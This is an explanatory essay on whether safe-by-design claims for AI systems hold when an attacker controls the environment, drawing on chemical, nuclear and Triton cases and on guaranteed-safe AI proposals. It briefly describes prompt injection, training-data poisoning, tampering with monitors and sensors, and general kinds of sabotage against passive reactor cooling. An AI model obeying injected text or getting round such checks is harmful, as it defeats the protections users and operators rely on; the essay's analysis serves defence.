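# Safe-by-design claims for AI systems when an attacker controls the environment

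## What does "safe by design" mean, and what does an attacker change?

A system is *safe by design* if its safety comes from how it is built rather than from someone supervising it while it runs. Engineers of chemical plants, reactors and machine tools developed the idea, and AI researchers and developers have adopted it. Some claim that an assistant's architecture prevents it from leaking its user's data. Others base their safety claims on a mathematical proof that rules out a class of harmful actions, a system with no goals of its own, a chip that runs only approved software, or a published model from which the makers have removed a dangerous ability.

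Every safe-by-design claim depends on an *environment*, which is everything outside the safety mechanism that has to be right for the claim to hold. For an AI system, this includes the text and images it receives, its tools, its users, the software around it, the hardware and the building that houses it. Engineers mostly assume that nothing in the environment is trying to cause harm. Parts wear out, operators make mistakes, and floods happen at a rate that past records help to estimate. An attacker, however, chooses the environment because it leads to harm.

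### Hazards and safeguards

*Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2004) defines a *hazard* as a characteristic of a material, or of the conditions of its use, that can cause harm. One of its examples is a lawn mower, whose hazard is its sharp, fast blade. The AI counterpart is a dangerous capability, permission or action. An assistant that can transfer money, for example, has such a hazard whatever its instructions are.

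*Inherent safety* means the hazard is absent. Hendershot gives the example of a string trimmer, which cuts grass without a blade. He also suggests using sheep, but acknowledges that they bring other problems. He credits the concept to Trevor Kletz of the chemical company ICI, who first set it out in 1978.

*Passive safety* leaves the hazard in place but adds a barrier that works without power, signals or decisions. The mower's deck, the metal housing over the blade, keeps feet out. *Active safety* needs a mechanism that senses, decides and acts, such as the mower's dead man's switch, which disengages the blade when the operator lets go of the handle. Procedural measures include training the operator to wear steel-toed shoes. Hendershot ranks the four kinds of measure, from most to least reliable, as inherent, passive, active and procedural, but says this order holds "usually (but not always)".

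Engineers do not fully agree on what counts as passive safety. Hendershot excludes anything with moving parts. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tried that definition for reactors but dropped it. The IAEA's *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991) instead calls a component passive if it needs no external input to operate, partly to include rupture discs, plates that move when they burst under excess pressure. The IAEA's definition is more useful for software, because software has no moving parts.

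*Fail-safe* describes what happens after something breaks. Suppose a cable runs from the mower's handle to the blade clutch, and a spring opens the clutch when the cable goes slack. The mower is fail-safe if the cable snaps, because the blade stops, but not if the cable rusts in place, because the blade keeps turning. The IAEA insists that the term has meaning only for a stated failure in a stated situation.

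A system is *safe by construction* if its architecture, or a proof about it, supposedly rules out a whole class of harmful behaviour. A mower would qualify if its blade could turn only while the force of a hand on the handle held the clutch closed. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2014) gives a real example under the motto "can't rather than don't". Ford designed punch presses that start only when the worker presses two buttons, one with each hand, so neither hand can be in the press when it closes. AIChE calls the accident impossible, which is true for one worker at an intact press. But the worker has a free hand if a wedge holds down one button or a colleague presses it. The safety claim therefore holds only if one person operates the press and both buttons work. Such a condition on the system's surroundings is an *environment assumption*.

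Somebody who wants the mower to hurt its owner can defeat the switch with a cable tie around the handle and remove the deck with a spanner. The trimmer is harder to turn against its owner because it has no blade to expose, so the attacker would have to bring one and find a way to fit it. The IAEA's definitions already cover part of this problem. The IAEA describes passive devices as still open to "willful human interference", and a "foolproof" design as protecting only against mistakes that are "well-intentioned".

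The IAEA equates inherent safety with absolute safety. A plant with no combustible materials is inherently safe against fire, whatever else happens during an accident. That seems right for accidents but is less clear for attacks, because a person can bring petrol in. Against an attacker, even inherent safety depends on the assumption that nobody can put the hazard back, and how well that assumption holds varies greatly between a reactor, a chemical plant and a downloaded AI model.

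Inherent safety is also always safety from a particular hazard. In Hendershot's example, water-based latex paint is inherently safer than solvent-based paint with respect to fire, but microbes can grow in it. The IAEA asked engineers not to call a whole nuclear plant "inherently safe", since no reactor of practical size eliminates every hazard. It also tested its definitions, treating one as wrong if it would have let someone describe Three Mile Island or Chernobyl as inherently safe before their accidents. The same test would be useful for definitions of "safe by design" in AI. Nobody can check a claim that a system is safe by design unless the claim names the harm.

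### From engineering to machine learning

*Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) collects 24 principles from the safety engineering literature and sorts them into four categories. *Inherently safe design* excludes the hazard, as when an airship's builders use a gas other than hydrogen. *Safety reserves* are spare strength, such as a bridge that can bear twice its expected load. *Safe failure* means that the system stays safe when it stops working properly, as with a fuse or a dead man's switch. *Procedural safeguards* are measures outside the core design, including audits, training and warning signs. A single category can include both passive and active measures, since a fuse is passive and a dead man's switch is active, but both provide safe failure.

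*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) brought these ideas to AI. Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, started from a definition of safety as reducing both risk and uncertainty about outcomes bad enough to count as harm. Risk is expected harm, which can be calculated only when the probabilities are known. Uncertainty is what remains when they are unknown. Ordinary machine learning addresses only risk, because it picks the model with the lowest average error on a set of examples and assumes that later cases will resemble them. Varshney then went through the four categories.

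For inherently safe design, he proposed models that people can understand and input features with a causal connection to the outcome. Both help developers find and exclude accidental patterns in the training data. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) added that explaining an opaque model after the fact does not count as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses to decide.

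Safety reserves became a worst-case calculation. Let $\theta$ stand for whatever the developers do not know about the conditions of use. Let $R(h,\theta)$ be the expected loss of model $h$ under those conditions, and $R^*(\theta)$ the loss of the best model that someone who knew $\theta$ could have chosen. The developers then look for the model that keeps

$$\max_{\theta}\,\bigl[R(h,\theta)-R^*(\theta)\bigr]$$

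small, so that even in the worst case the model is not much worse than the best available.

The "reject option" is a form of safe failure in which the model declines to answer and a person takes over. The model usually declines when an input is close to the boundary between two answers, but Varshney warned that this closeness means little in regions where the model has seen no training data. Varshney and Alemzadeh noted that a person needs time to take over. When decisions take milliseconds, only something like a dead man's switch would work. For procedural safeguards, Varshney suggested interfaces that guide non-specialists, and open code and data that outsiders can audit.

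Inherent safety translates least well to machine learning. Even after developers have removed one kind of misleading pattern from an interpretable loan model, it can still refuse the wrong people. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the same four categories to self-driving cars, set inherently safe AI aside as far off, and focused on safe failure and safety margins.

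Varshney's scheme mainly addresses conditions that differ from the training data by chance. An attacker looks for inputs on which the model is confident but wrong, and the reject option never triggers on those inputs. The worst-case formula is the exception because it ignores how likely each $\theta$ is, but someone still has to decide which values of $\theta$ to include.

### The conditional guarantee

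The same structure appears in nearly every safe-by-design claim. Write $M$ for the system, $e$ for an environment, $E$ for the set of environments that satisfy the assumptions, and $S$ for the safety property. The claim is then a *conditional guarantee*:

$$\text{for every } e \in E:\quad M \text{ running in } e \text{ satisfies } S.$$

For the mower, $S$ could be "the blade does not turn while nobody holds the handle". $E$ contains the environments in which only an operator's hand presses the handle down and the cable works. If someone holds the handle down with a cable tie, the mower is no longer in an environment in $E$. The guarantee is still true, but it no longer covers the mower.

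Let $A$ be the set of environments that a given attacker can produce. The guarantee survives that attacker only if

$$A \subseteq E,$$

that is, if every environment within the attacker's power is one that the guarantee covers. Falling outside $E$ does not mean that harm follows, since the attack may fail for some other reason. It means that the design no longer gives any ground for expecting safety.

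A gap in $E$ may be tolerable if only accidents can take the environment outside $E$. If that happens on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years, an operator can weigh that rate against the effort of closing the gap. An attacker who can create those conditions will not wait for them to occur by chance, so the operator can no longer rely on that rate.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that safety makes sense only in relation to an environment, because that is where the hazards are, so $E$ needs close scrutiny even without an attacker. Bloomfield and Rushby both have long experience with the assurance of critical systems such as flight controls. They note that American aviation regulators certify aircraft, engines and propellers for this reason, and never software by itself. According to them, no modern aircraft has crashed because its software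 failed to meet its safety requirements. The errors were in the requirements, and sometimes in the description of the environment or the hazard analysis behind them. Their example is the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with a fault in a single sensor. In the formula's terms, engineers had good evidence that $M$ satisfied $S$ throughout $E$, but $S$ or $E$ was wrong. Proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI, which would prove the formula from a mathematical model of the world, have the same problem.

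Engineers cannot list every environment, so they usually bound $E$ by its worst credible members, called *design basis events*, such as the largest tsunami that a reactor must withstand. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the method extends to *design basis threats*, which describe hostile people. They also separate safety, where the system harms its environment, from security, where the environment harms the system. An attack on an AI assistant often involves both kinds of harm, as when a hostile message corrupts the assistant and the assistant then harms someone else.

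### Two barriers, by accident and on purpose

Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, counts multiple independent barriers among the principles that many fields of engineering share. The mower has two. When an operator slips, the switch should stop the blade, and the deck should keep the foot away from it in any case. Suppose that each fails once in 1,000 demands, a demand being an occasion on which the barrier has to work. If the failures are independent, both fail together with probability

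$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1}{1{,}000}=\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, and Bloomfield and Rushby caution that engineers cannot simply assume they are. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both barriers, such as a bad repair, the chance that both fail rises to about one in 10,000, and an attacker raises it much further.

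| What happens | Chance that both barriers fail on one demand |
|---|---|
| Accident, independent failures | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Accident, one failure in ten disables both | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Attacker can disable one barrier | 1 in 1,000 |
| Attacker can disable both barriers | certain |

An attacker who cannot disable anything may still be able to repeat the demand. If the chance of joint failure is one in a million per try, a million independent tries give a 63% chance of at least one joint failure. With one barrier already gone, a thousand tries give the same chance. Accidents beside a mower don't happen a million times to one person, but a script can send a million requests to software. Software failures also often recur, so if a filter misses one input in 1,000, an attacker who finds such an input can send it again and expect it to work.

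Hansson's own example is the *Titanic*, whose builders trusted the watertight compartments so much that they provided lifeboats for only about half of the people aboard. He argues that a good engineer keeps the lifeboats even when the calculation shows no need for them, because the calculation may be wrong. The argument also applies to attacks, but a second barrier adds protection against an attacker only if defeating it takes some access or skill that defeating the first did not.

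### How far the attacker reaches

*Attacker's reach* means the parts of the system and its environment that a given attacker can change. We distinguish four levels of reach for AI systems.

1. What the system reads. The attacker writes an email, a web page or a document and waits for the system to process it. *Prompt injection* is text placed in such material so that the system follows the attacker's instructions. Physical objects work too: Li, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Trustworthy AI*, mention patterned glasses that let the wearer evade a face verification system. The cable tie is the mower's version, since it gives the switch a false signal that a hand is there.

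2. The tools, users and software around the system. Here the attacker controls a program that the system calls, changes a setting, or deceives the person who approves its actions. Telling the mower's owner that the deck only clogs and had better come off is an attack at this level.

3. The computer it runs on. Someone with control of the machine may be able to read and alter memory, stop a monitoring program, or feed the system a false picture of everything outside. A proof about a program normally presumes that the processor executes the program as written. Li and colleagues remark that wearing the glasses is easy and changing the image data in memory is hard, which is the distance between the first level and this one.

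4. The system's own weights and code. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its behaviour. With an *open-weight model*, whose developer publishes them, anyone can run and alter a copy. The formula then fails in a different way. The attacker has swapped $M$ for some other system $M'$, and a guarantee about $M$ does not apply to it.

A higher level of control doesn't always include the lower ones. An attacker who controls the computer usually also controls what the system reads, and often its weights. But an attacker can also influence the weights remotely by planting samples in the training data, which researchers call poisoning. And someone who downloads an open-weight model has complete control over that copy, but this doesn't give them any control over the copy that a hospital runs.

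### Threat model and trusted base

A *threat model* is a statement of what is to be protected, from whom, what the attacker can do, and what the attacker is assumed unable to do. Hansson asks of any safe design, "safe against what?", and leaves open whether the answer includes malevolent use by criminals or terrorists. Bridge builders are traditionally responsible for the bridge's strength, but not for people who throw things from it. A threat model settles such questions in advance, which fixes the set $A$.

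The *trusted base* is the set of components that must work correctly and stay uncompromised for the guarantee to hold. A component is "trusted" if the guarantee depends on it, even if it is badly written. A small base leaves less to check and defend, but a small base that the attacker can reach is worse than a large one that they can't.

Suppose an email assistant can send messages only through a separate program, which checks each recipient against a list the user has approved. This design guarantees that no message goes to an address off the list. The trusted base includes the checking program, the list, the user's login and the computer beneath them, but not the language model. An attacker who fills the inbox with prompt injections cannot break the guarantee. Neither can one who has tampered with only the model's weights, even though that is the fourth level of reach. But an attacker at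 the second level who gets an address added to the list can have the user's mail sent there while the checking program works as designed.

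## Do inherent and passive safety survive sabotage in factories and reactors?

Trevor Kletz called his 1978 article on inherent safety *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak*. In 1974, a pipe had given way at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, and hot cyclohexane escaped and exploded, killing 28 people. The works kept a lot of cyclohexane in circulation because each pass through its reactors converted only a small part of it. While other engineers drew lessons about pipes and procedures, Kletz asked why the process had to hold so much cyclohexane.

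Kletz's principle applies whatever causes a leak, so it should cover sabotage too. In December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate escaped from a tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Union Carbide, the American company that owned most of the plant, said a worker had deliberately let water into the tank. Its critics blamed bad maintenance. Kletz's point holds either way, because methyl isocyanate was an intermediate between the plant's raw materials and its product, and the plant stored it for convenience.

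### Removing the hazard or moving it

Blue Plains, the sewage works that serves Washington, D.C., used to keep chlorine and sulphur dioxide in rail tank cars. Within weeks of the September 2001 attacks, its operators replaced the chlorine with bleach, so even an intruder who got past every guard could no longer open a tank of chlorine.

That autumn, Senator Jon Corzine proposed making such changes compulsory wherever practicable. Chemical companies opposed him and the bill failed. In 2006 Congress authorised federal security rules for chemical sites, but it barred the Department of Homeland Security from rejecting a site's plan for lacking a particular measure. The department could therefore require a site to meet a level of security, but not to switch to a different chemical. Congress let the programme lapse in July 2023.

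Supporters of a legal duty argued that a determined group can defeat fences, guards and cameras, but can't blow up a tank that has been removed. Opponents answered that engineers have no agreed measure of inherent safety, so officials would be second-guessing thousands of different processes. They also argued that a site often removes a hazard by transferring it to someone else.

A hypothetical waterworks shows how that happens. Suppose it uses 90 tonnes of chlorine a year, delivered in a single rail car. If it switches to one-tonne cylinders, ten to a lorry, the most that one container can release falls from 90 tonnes to one, but nine lorries a year now drive through the town. An engineer who considers only accidents adds up the risk of every trip and connection, and the total may go up or down. An attacker who wants the largest possible cloud no longer has a 90-tonne target at the waterworks,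 but a lorry in traffic has no fence around it. Switching to bleach would remove the chlorine from the town, but manufacturers make bleach from chlorine, so the large tank would be at their plant instead.

Moving the chlorine hazard from waterworks to a bleach factory can still be worthwhile. A bleach factory with few neighbours is a less attractive target than a sewage works in a capital city, and one well-guarded factory can supply many waterworks. An attacker can no longer cause a large chlorine release at the waterworks, however much access they gain there, and no fence could achieve that. People who live near the bleach factory gain nothing and may be worse off.

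### Cooling a reactor without pumps

A reactor's designers can't fully follow Kletz, because running a reactor produces the radioactive material that makes it dangerous. But they can remove particular hazards. Liquid sodium cools a reactor at close to atmospheric pressure, so no high-pressure water can burst a pipe, but sodium burns in air. Taconi (2024), in *Physical and Chemical Based Sabotage of Advanced Reactor Concepts*, argued more generally that in four types of advanced reactor, the physical and chemical properties that add inherent safety also raise security concerns that today's water-cooled reactors don't have.

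One hazard that remains in every design is *decay heat*. After the chain reaction stops, the radioactive products in the fuel go on releasing heat. A standard approximation for a reactor that ran at power $P_0$ for $T$ seconds and stopped $t$ seconds ago is

$$\frac{P(t)}{P_0}\approx 0.062\,\bigl[t^{-0.2}-(t+T)^{-0.2}\bigr].$$

After a year of operation, a reactor's decay heat is about 6% of full power one second after shutdown, 1% after an hour and 0.4% after a day. A reactor that produces 1,000 megawatts of heat therefore still needs to shed about 10 megawatts an hour after it stops. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the running reactors shut down as intended, but the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling and three cores melted.

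Passive decay-heat removal does without that power. In one common arrangement, outside air enters through inlets, flows past the hot reactor vessel, warms up and rises through a chimney. The rising air draws in more cold air behind it. A hotter vessel produces a stronger draught, so the system adjusts itself without a sensor or a controller. The pressure that drives the air is

$$\Delta p = g\,H\,(\rho_{\text{cold}}-\rho_{\text{hot}}),$$

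where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $H$ the height of the warm column and $\rho$ the density of the air. With a 20-metre chimney, outside air at 20 °C and warm air at 150 °C, $\Delta p$ is about 73 pascals, less than a thousandth of atmospheric pressure. A draught that weak needs wide, clear passages.

The IAEA's 1991 report on safety terms sorts passive systems into four categories according to what each needs to work. The last column below adds what that means for an attacker.

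| Category | What the system may rely on | Example | What an attacker could go after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Solid structure only | Metal cladding around the fuel | The structure |
| B | Also a moving fluid | Cooling by natural air circulation | Also the fluid and its path |
| C | Also moving mechanical parts | A relief valve that opens under pressure | Also the moving parts |
| D | Also a signal to start it, with stored energy or gravity doing the work | Shutdown rods that drop when electronics release them | Also the signal and whatever produces it |

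The IAEA treated Category D as a borderline case, in which the safety function is started actively but carried out passively. An attacker may be able to defeat it by sending a false signal or blocking a real one, sometimes from another country, whereas sabotage in Categories A to C requires someone to physically affect the equipment.

### Nine kinds of sabotage

Researchers at four American national laboratories have studied how someone might attack passive cooling systems. Lisowski, Bucknor and colleagues presented their method and first judgements in *Identifying Sabotage Risks and Adversarial Threats to Passive Decay Heat Removal Systems* at an IAEA conference in October 2024. They noted that earlier work on sabotage had concentrated on active systems, and that little had been written about threats specific to passive ones.

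The analysis derives nine kinds of sabotage from the ways any fluid cooling system can fail. Details of particular designs were left out on purpose.

| Kind of sabotage | Their judgement, in general terms |
|---|---|
| Changing the coolant's properties | Mostly takes large quantities that staff would notice; some variants take less and could have major consequences, but need inside access |
| Blocking the flow | Minor for one blockage, moderate for several at once |
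| Changing the coolant's physical state | Generally unlikely; moderate consequences |
| Disabling pumps, valves or sensors | Little effect, because natural circulation continues |
| Breaking the flow path with outside energy | Potentially serious inside the plant, but hard to get close enough |
| Reversing the flow | Unlikely; could degrade cooling and damage components |
| Introducing foreign material | Unlikely; other forms of heat transfer may continue |
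| Altering the flow path | Depends on the coolant and on whether a parallel circuit remains |
| Draining the coolant | Unlikely; a second circuit usually continues |

The fourth row is the best evidence that passive safety can survive an attack. An attacker who shuts down the pumps of a conventional plant and defeats its backups can melt the core. The same attack achieves very little against many passive designs, because the coolant keeps circulating without pumps. Lisowski and colleagues add that designers often choose valves that leave the system in an acceptable state when they fail. The attacks in the other eight rows target what the passive system does need, which is enough of the right coolant moving in the right direction along an open path.

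The researchers rank threats by scoring the credibility and consequence of each from 1 to 5. A credibility of 1 means the event is extremely unlikely, and 5 means it is highly likely and the plant's decision makers or the security services consider it credible. A consequence of 1 means negligible harm, and 5 means deaths, heavy economic losses or significant environmental damage. The scales come from an American military standard for system safety. Engineering analysis and computer models inform the scores, but the researchers admit that assigning them is ultimately subjective. Their conference paper does not give the scores for each threat.

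A low credibility score here is a judgement about how hard the attack would be and whether someone would notice. Unlike a pump's failure rate, it can't be calculated from past events, because nobody has a record of attacks to count. The judgement depends largely on active and procedural measures. Plant monitoring would detect contaminated coolant, guards would respond to someone at an air inlet, and air traffic control makes a deliberate crash into a chimney less likely. Securing the cooling system therefore requires people and power, even though the cooling works without them. The same design could deserve a different score at a remote site with few staff.

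The score also depends on the attacker. Lisowski and colleagues assume one person or a small group of accomplices, from inside or outside the plant, with no foreign country or larger organisation directing them. That assumption matters most for blockages. These systems have several inlets and outlets so that cooling continues if one is blocked, and the researchers rate the risk from a single blockage as low and acceptable. Simultaneous blockages could raise it to an undesirable level. Several inlets seldom clog on the same day by accident, but a saboteur can plan to block them together, as with the mower's switch and deck. Whether the plan works depends on how far apart the inlets are, how many people take part and how soon the guards arrive, so a larger and better-organised group might succeed where the assumed one would fail.

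Time matters in the other attacks as well. In *Unique Sabotage Targets for Advanced Reactors* (2021), Mousseau of Sandia National Laboratories wrote that the consequences are minimal if the passive system removes the decay heat before the reactor suffers significant damage. So a saboteur may only need to slow the cooling during the first hours, when the fuel produces the most heat. Mousseau also warned that an insider who understands the reactor may be able to reverse some passive processes. He called for new simulations to assess whether passive systems would remove the heat in time.

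Argonne National Laboratory, where Lisowski works, has a large test facility for cooling by natural convection. *Playing the “bad guy” to enhance next-generation safety* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that researchers there looked for weak spots that people with authorised access could exploit, such as a hatch left open or a blocked cooling path, and gave the most likely scenarios to two colleagues to test. The team concluded that nuclear plants are very safe but could be vulnerable in unlikely scenarios. The article gives no temperatures, flow rates or success rates. Until the laboratory publishes some, the case for passive cooling under attack rests on physics and expert judgement, with little public test data.

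### Giving the attacker every computer

*An Efficient Graded Approach for the Design of Secure Instrumentation and Control* (Maccarone, James and colleagues, 2023) describes the Tiered Cybersecurity Analysis, a stricter procedure that another group at Sandia developed for attacks through a plant's computers. It has three tiers, and each later tier covers only the attack scenarios that the previous one did not resolve.

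In Tier 1 the attacker controls every digital system, component and network in the plant, and only the physical limits of the plant constrain what they can do. Let $U$ be the set of all command sequences that the plant's equipment can physically carry out. A design feature earns credit only if

$$\text{for every } u \in U:\quad \text{the unacceptable consequence does not occur.}$$

The analysts ask whether safety features also stop the most capable attacker, and whether an attacker could cause accident conditions that the safety analysis had dismissed as unlikely. Delaying the harm is useful but doesn't count at this stage, because the harm still happens. The resulting guarantee is still conditional, but it no longer assumes that the computers are uncompromised.

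In Tier 2, the analysts assume that an attacker who reaches the right system will succeed, so they look for ways to block access through physical entry, wired networks, wireless networks, and portable devices such as USB sticks. They prefer measures that don't rely on detection, such as a *data diode*, which lets data flow in only one direction.

Tier 3 is task denial, where the attacker already has access and active measures such as intrusion detection have to keep them from completing the attack. The order of the tiers resembles Hendershot's ranking of safety measures, with the physical design first, passive barriers next and active defences last. Money is part of the reason for this order, because if physics rules out an attack, the operator doesn't have to pay someone to watch for it for the next 60 years.

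Maccarone and colleagues tried the method on a hypothetical microreactor. They based it on public documents about Westinghouse's eVinci design and filled the gaps with engineering judgement. Motors turn *control drums* beside the core. Turning the drums in increases reactivity, which drives the chain reaction, and turning them out reduces it. The researchers worked through three scenarios, assuming in each that the attacker needs only one unsafe control action.

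In one scenario, the attacker uses the drums to raise the reactor's power until the emergency shutdown system activates. The researchers proposed a voltage regulator to limit the motors' speed and a physical mechanism to limit the drums' position in each operating mode. A fixed stop that blocked every dangerous position would do more than delay the attack. But limits that change with the operating mode need something to change them, which may be why the researchers did not count the attack as eliminated.

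In another scenario, the attacker uses the drums to reduce power. Doing this once would probably end in a safe shutdown, but doing it repeatedly could wear out the equipment and cost the operator a lot of money. The speed limit from the first scenario is a problem here because operators may need to turn the drums out quickly to stop the reactor. The researchers therefore suggested separate motors, a slow one for turning in and an unrestricted one for turning out, though this would make the machine more complicated.

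In the remaining scenario, the attacker sends the controller false reports of the drums' position, without tampering with the motors, so that the drums stay turned in while power rises. The proposed remedy was to compare several different sensors. That helps if only one sensor gives false readings, but the Tier 1 attacker controls all the digital ones.

The researchers concluded that their changes delayed the harm in all three cases but did not eliminate it, so they took all three to Tier 2. There they considered an attacker in the car park who gets in through a weak wireless network, and another who enters the site with a stolen badge. They judged that their first network design lacked passive protection against either attacker, and redrew it with four security levels. The most protected level contains emergency shutdown, decay-heat removal and containment. It has no wireless links, and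 staff may not use a maintenance laptop both there and on less protected equipment. The researchers did not carry out Tier 3, which requires a design finished down to the components.

These results do not amount to three defeats for passive safety. The drums are an active system that the researchers picked as a demonstration, and they did not put the passive cooling or the containment through Tier 1. They expected the emergency shutdown system to stop the reactor in two of the scenarios, and they provisionally rated that system as passive, in the IAEA's Category B. The rating looks generous, because Category B excludes moving parts, yet their network plan lists two shutdown rods, and the rules for that network level cover updates to programmable controllers. If a controller has to release the rods, the system belongs in Category D, and the Tier 1 attacker controls that controller.

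Real attackers may also combine actions. According to *ARCADE Analysis Methods & Validation Pathway* (Hahn, Beauchaine and colleagues, 2025), a full Tier 1 analysis had been infeasible with conventional tools. The obstacle is the number of combinations, since 100 possible unsafe commands form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, even before counting differences in timing and order. Sandia is trying to automate the search with ARCADE, which runs the commands on a simulated plant and records which ones push it past a safe limit.

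In a pilot on an open-source simulator of a water-cooled reactor, a small server took about 48 hours to try every pair of commands that the plant receives but does not need, one of the method's four kinds of unsafe action. Many pairs crossed some limit. When the researchers counted only overheated fuel, equipment on the steam side mattered little and the condensers hardly at all. The pilot did not cover the other three kinds, which are missing commands, commands at the wrong time, and commands that last too long or too short. Hahn and colleagues had also not yet validated the method. For now, an engineer's claim to have passed Tier 1 covers only the combinations that someone thought to try.

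### The American rule

The tiered analysis was still a proposal when Maccarone's group tested it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made it official guidance in March 2026, in *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants*. The guidance describes one acceptable way to comply with a federal rule, 10 CFR 73.110, and operators may propose others. The rule accompanies Part 53, a new, optional licensing route for reactors of any type. Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026, according to *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

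An operator who shows at the first tier that no cyberattack can lead to the harms named in the rule has much less to do afterwards, mainly checking modifications, training staff, managing and reviewing risks, and keeping records. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants evidence such as modelling or tests, and special attention to the supply chain. It warns that a passive or analogue device is safe from cyberattack only if nobody relies on digital equipment to build or maintain it. An attacker who has tampered with a digital calibration tool can cause an honest technician to set an analogue safety device wrongly.

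The guidance also does not require operators to analyse these cyberattacks in combination with physical tampering with fail-safe or analogue systems, or with the explosive destruction of passive features. This exclusion is deliberate, because other regulations deal with armed intruders. However, it means that a passive cooling duct can receive full credit as protection against hackers on the assumption that nobody has blocked it, which the guards have to ensure.

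How much the guards will have to do is now in dispute. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a draft revision, *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), which would open the tiered method to plants licensed under the older Parts 50 and 52. That month it also published a much wider proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), meant to reduce the regulatory burden while keeping reasonable assurance of safety and security. The proposal covers access authorisation and cybersecurity, among other things, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules*. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that owners could "dramatically weaken" their defences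 against terrorists. If the critics are right, the proposal would also undercut cyber analyses that never mention guards, because those analyses assume the passive equipment is still there.

Engineers are extending the second tier to particular reactor types. *Design of Defensive Cybersecurity Architectures for Sodium-Cooled Fast Reactors* (Maccarone, Brulles and colleagues, 2025) provides a template for denying attackers access to the functions that a sodium-cooled plant's physical design leaves unprotected.

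### Triton

The best-known attack on a plant's safety controllers took place at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017. Such plants have a *safety instrumented system*, a set of controllers, separate from the ones that run the process, that monitor pressures and temperatures and shut equipment down when a reading crosses a limit. They are a form of active safety, but they are fail-safe against many of their own faults because they shut the process down when they detect one.

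The plant used Triconex controllers from the French company Schneider Electric. Each has three main processors that run the same program and vote, so one faulty processor can't cause a dangerous decision. The attackers moved through the company's network to an engineering workstation that could reprogram the controllers. From there, they used malware, later named Triton, to put their own code into the controllers.

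Part of the plant shut down in June, and the staff took it for an equipment fault. After a second shutdown in August, investigators found the malware. The security firm FireEye made the attack public that December. It reported that the controllers had begun a safe shutdown after a check found that the program code in the redundant processors did not match. FireEye thought that the attackers were preparing to cause physical damage and had triggered the shutdown by mistake, since they could have stopped the plant more easily if that was all they wanted.

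The design assumed that only the plant's own engineers could change the safety program. The safety controllers were supposed to be unreachable from the office network, and each had a simple physical key switch that could block changes to its program. Someone had left the switch in the position that allows changes. A remote attacker could not turn the key, but the protection still depended on a person turning it back after maintenance.

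The three processors did not help keep the attackers out either, because someone who can reprogram the controller can give all three the same bad instructions, and they will then agree. The Argonne study assumed a different kind of attacker. In charges made public in 2022, the US Department of Justice accused an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute of involvement in the attack, but he has not been tried.

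A Tier 1 analysis would have assumed from the start that the attacker had taken over the safety controllers, then examined what else could limit the harm. At a petrochemical plant, that might be the relief valves, the strength of the vessels and, as Kletz would have pointed out, the amount of dangerous material inside them.

The plant lost production in the fail-safe shutdowns, but there were no reports of injuries or of a toxic release, and the second shutdown led investigators to the intruders. Under the American nuclear guidance, an attack that merely makes a safety system shut down properly doesn't count as an adverse impact, though a refinery owner may count the lost production as one. The shutdown also depended on luck. The controllers checked whether their processors agreed, but could not verify who had written the code. If the attackers had loaded the same working program into all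 three processors, that check would probably have passed.

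## What does a proof of safety promise when its assumptions can be attacked?

The check that exposed the Triton attackers could show whether three copies of a program matched, but not whether the program was safe. A mathematical proof can show safety. Engineers state what the program must never do, and a computer checks an argument that covers every possible input, including those nobody thought to test. Some AI researchers want to extend such proofs to AI systems that act in the physical world.

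### Three components and a certificate

The best-known proposal is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which describes a family of approaches with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks whether the AI, or a single action it proposes, meets the specification according to the world model, and issues a certificate that others can check. The AI can remain a black box because its proposals take effect only after passing the verifier.

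Consider a hypothetical waterworks where an AI decides how much chlorine to add. The specification is that the water never contains more than 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre. In the world model, the concentration is the dose $D$, in milligrams per second, divided by the flow $F$, in litres per second. A meter measures the flow, and the world model includes the assumption that the true flow is at least 98% of the meter's reading $r$. It follows that

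$$\frac{D}{F}\le\frac{D}{0.98\,r},$$

so the verifier can approve any dose up to $4\times 0.98\,r$. When the meter reads 1,000 litres per second, the limit is 3,920 milligrams per second. This tiny proof covers every dose that the AI could propose, whether the AI is competent, faulty or malicious.

Now an attacker tampers with the meter so that it reads 1,000 litres per second when only 500 are flowing. The verifier approves a dose of 3,920 milligrams per second, and the water contains 7.84 milligrams per litre, almost twice the limit. The proof is still correct, but the attacker has made one of its assumptions about the environment false, so the certificate no longer covers this waterworks.

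The same dependence is visible in the formal definition that Dalrymple and colleagues give. A guaranteed safe AI system is a tuple

$$\langle \pi, m, \psi, V_\psi\rangle,$$

where $\pi$ is the AI's policy, or rule for choosing actions, $m$ is the world model, $\psi$ the specification and $V_\psi$ the verifier. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier calculates or estimates that number. The real waterworks is not in the tuple. It comes in only through $m$.

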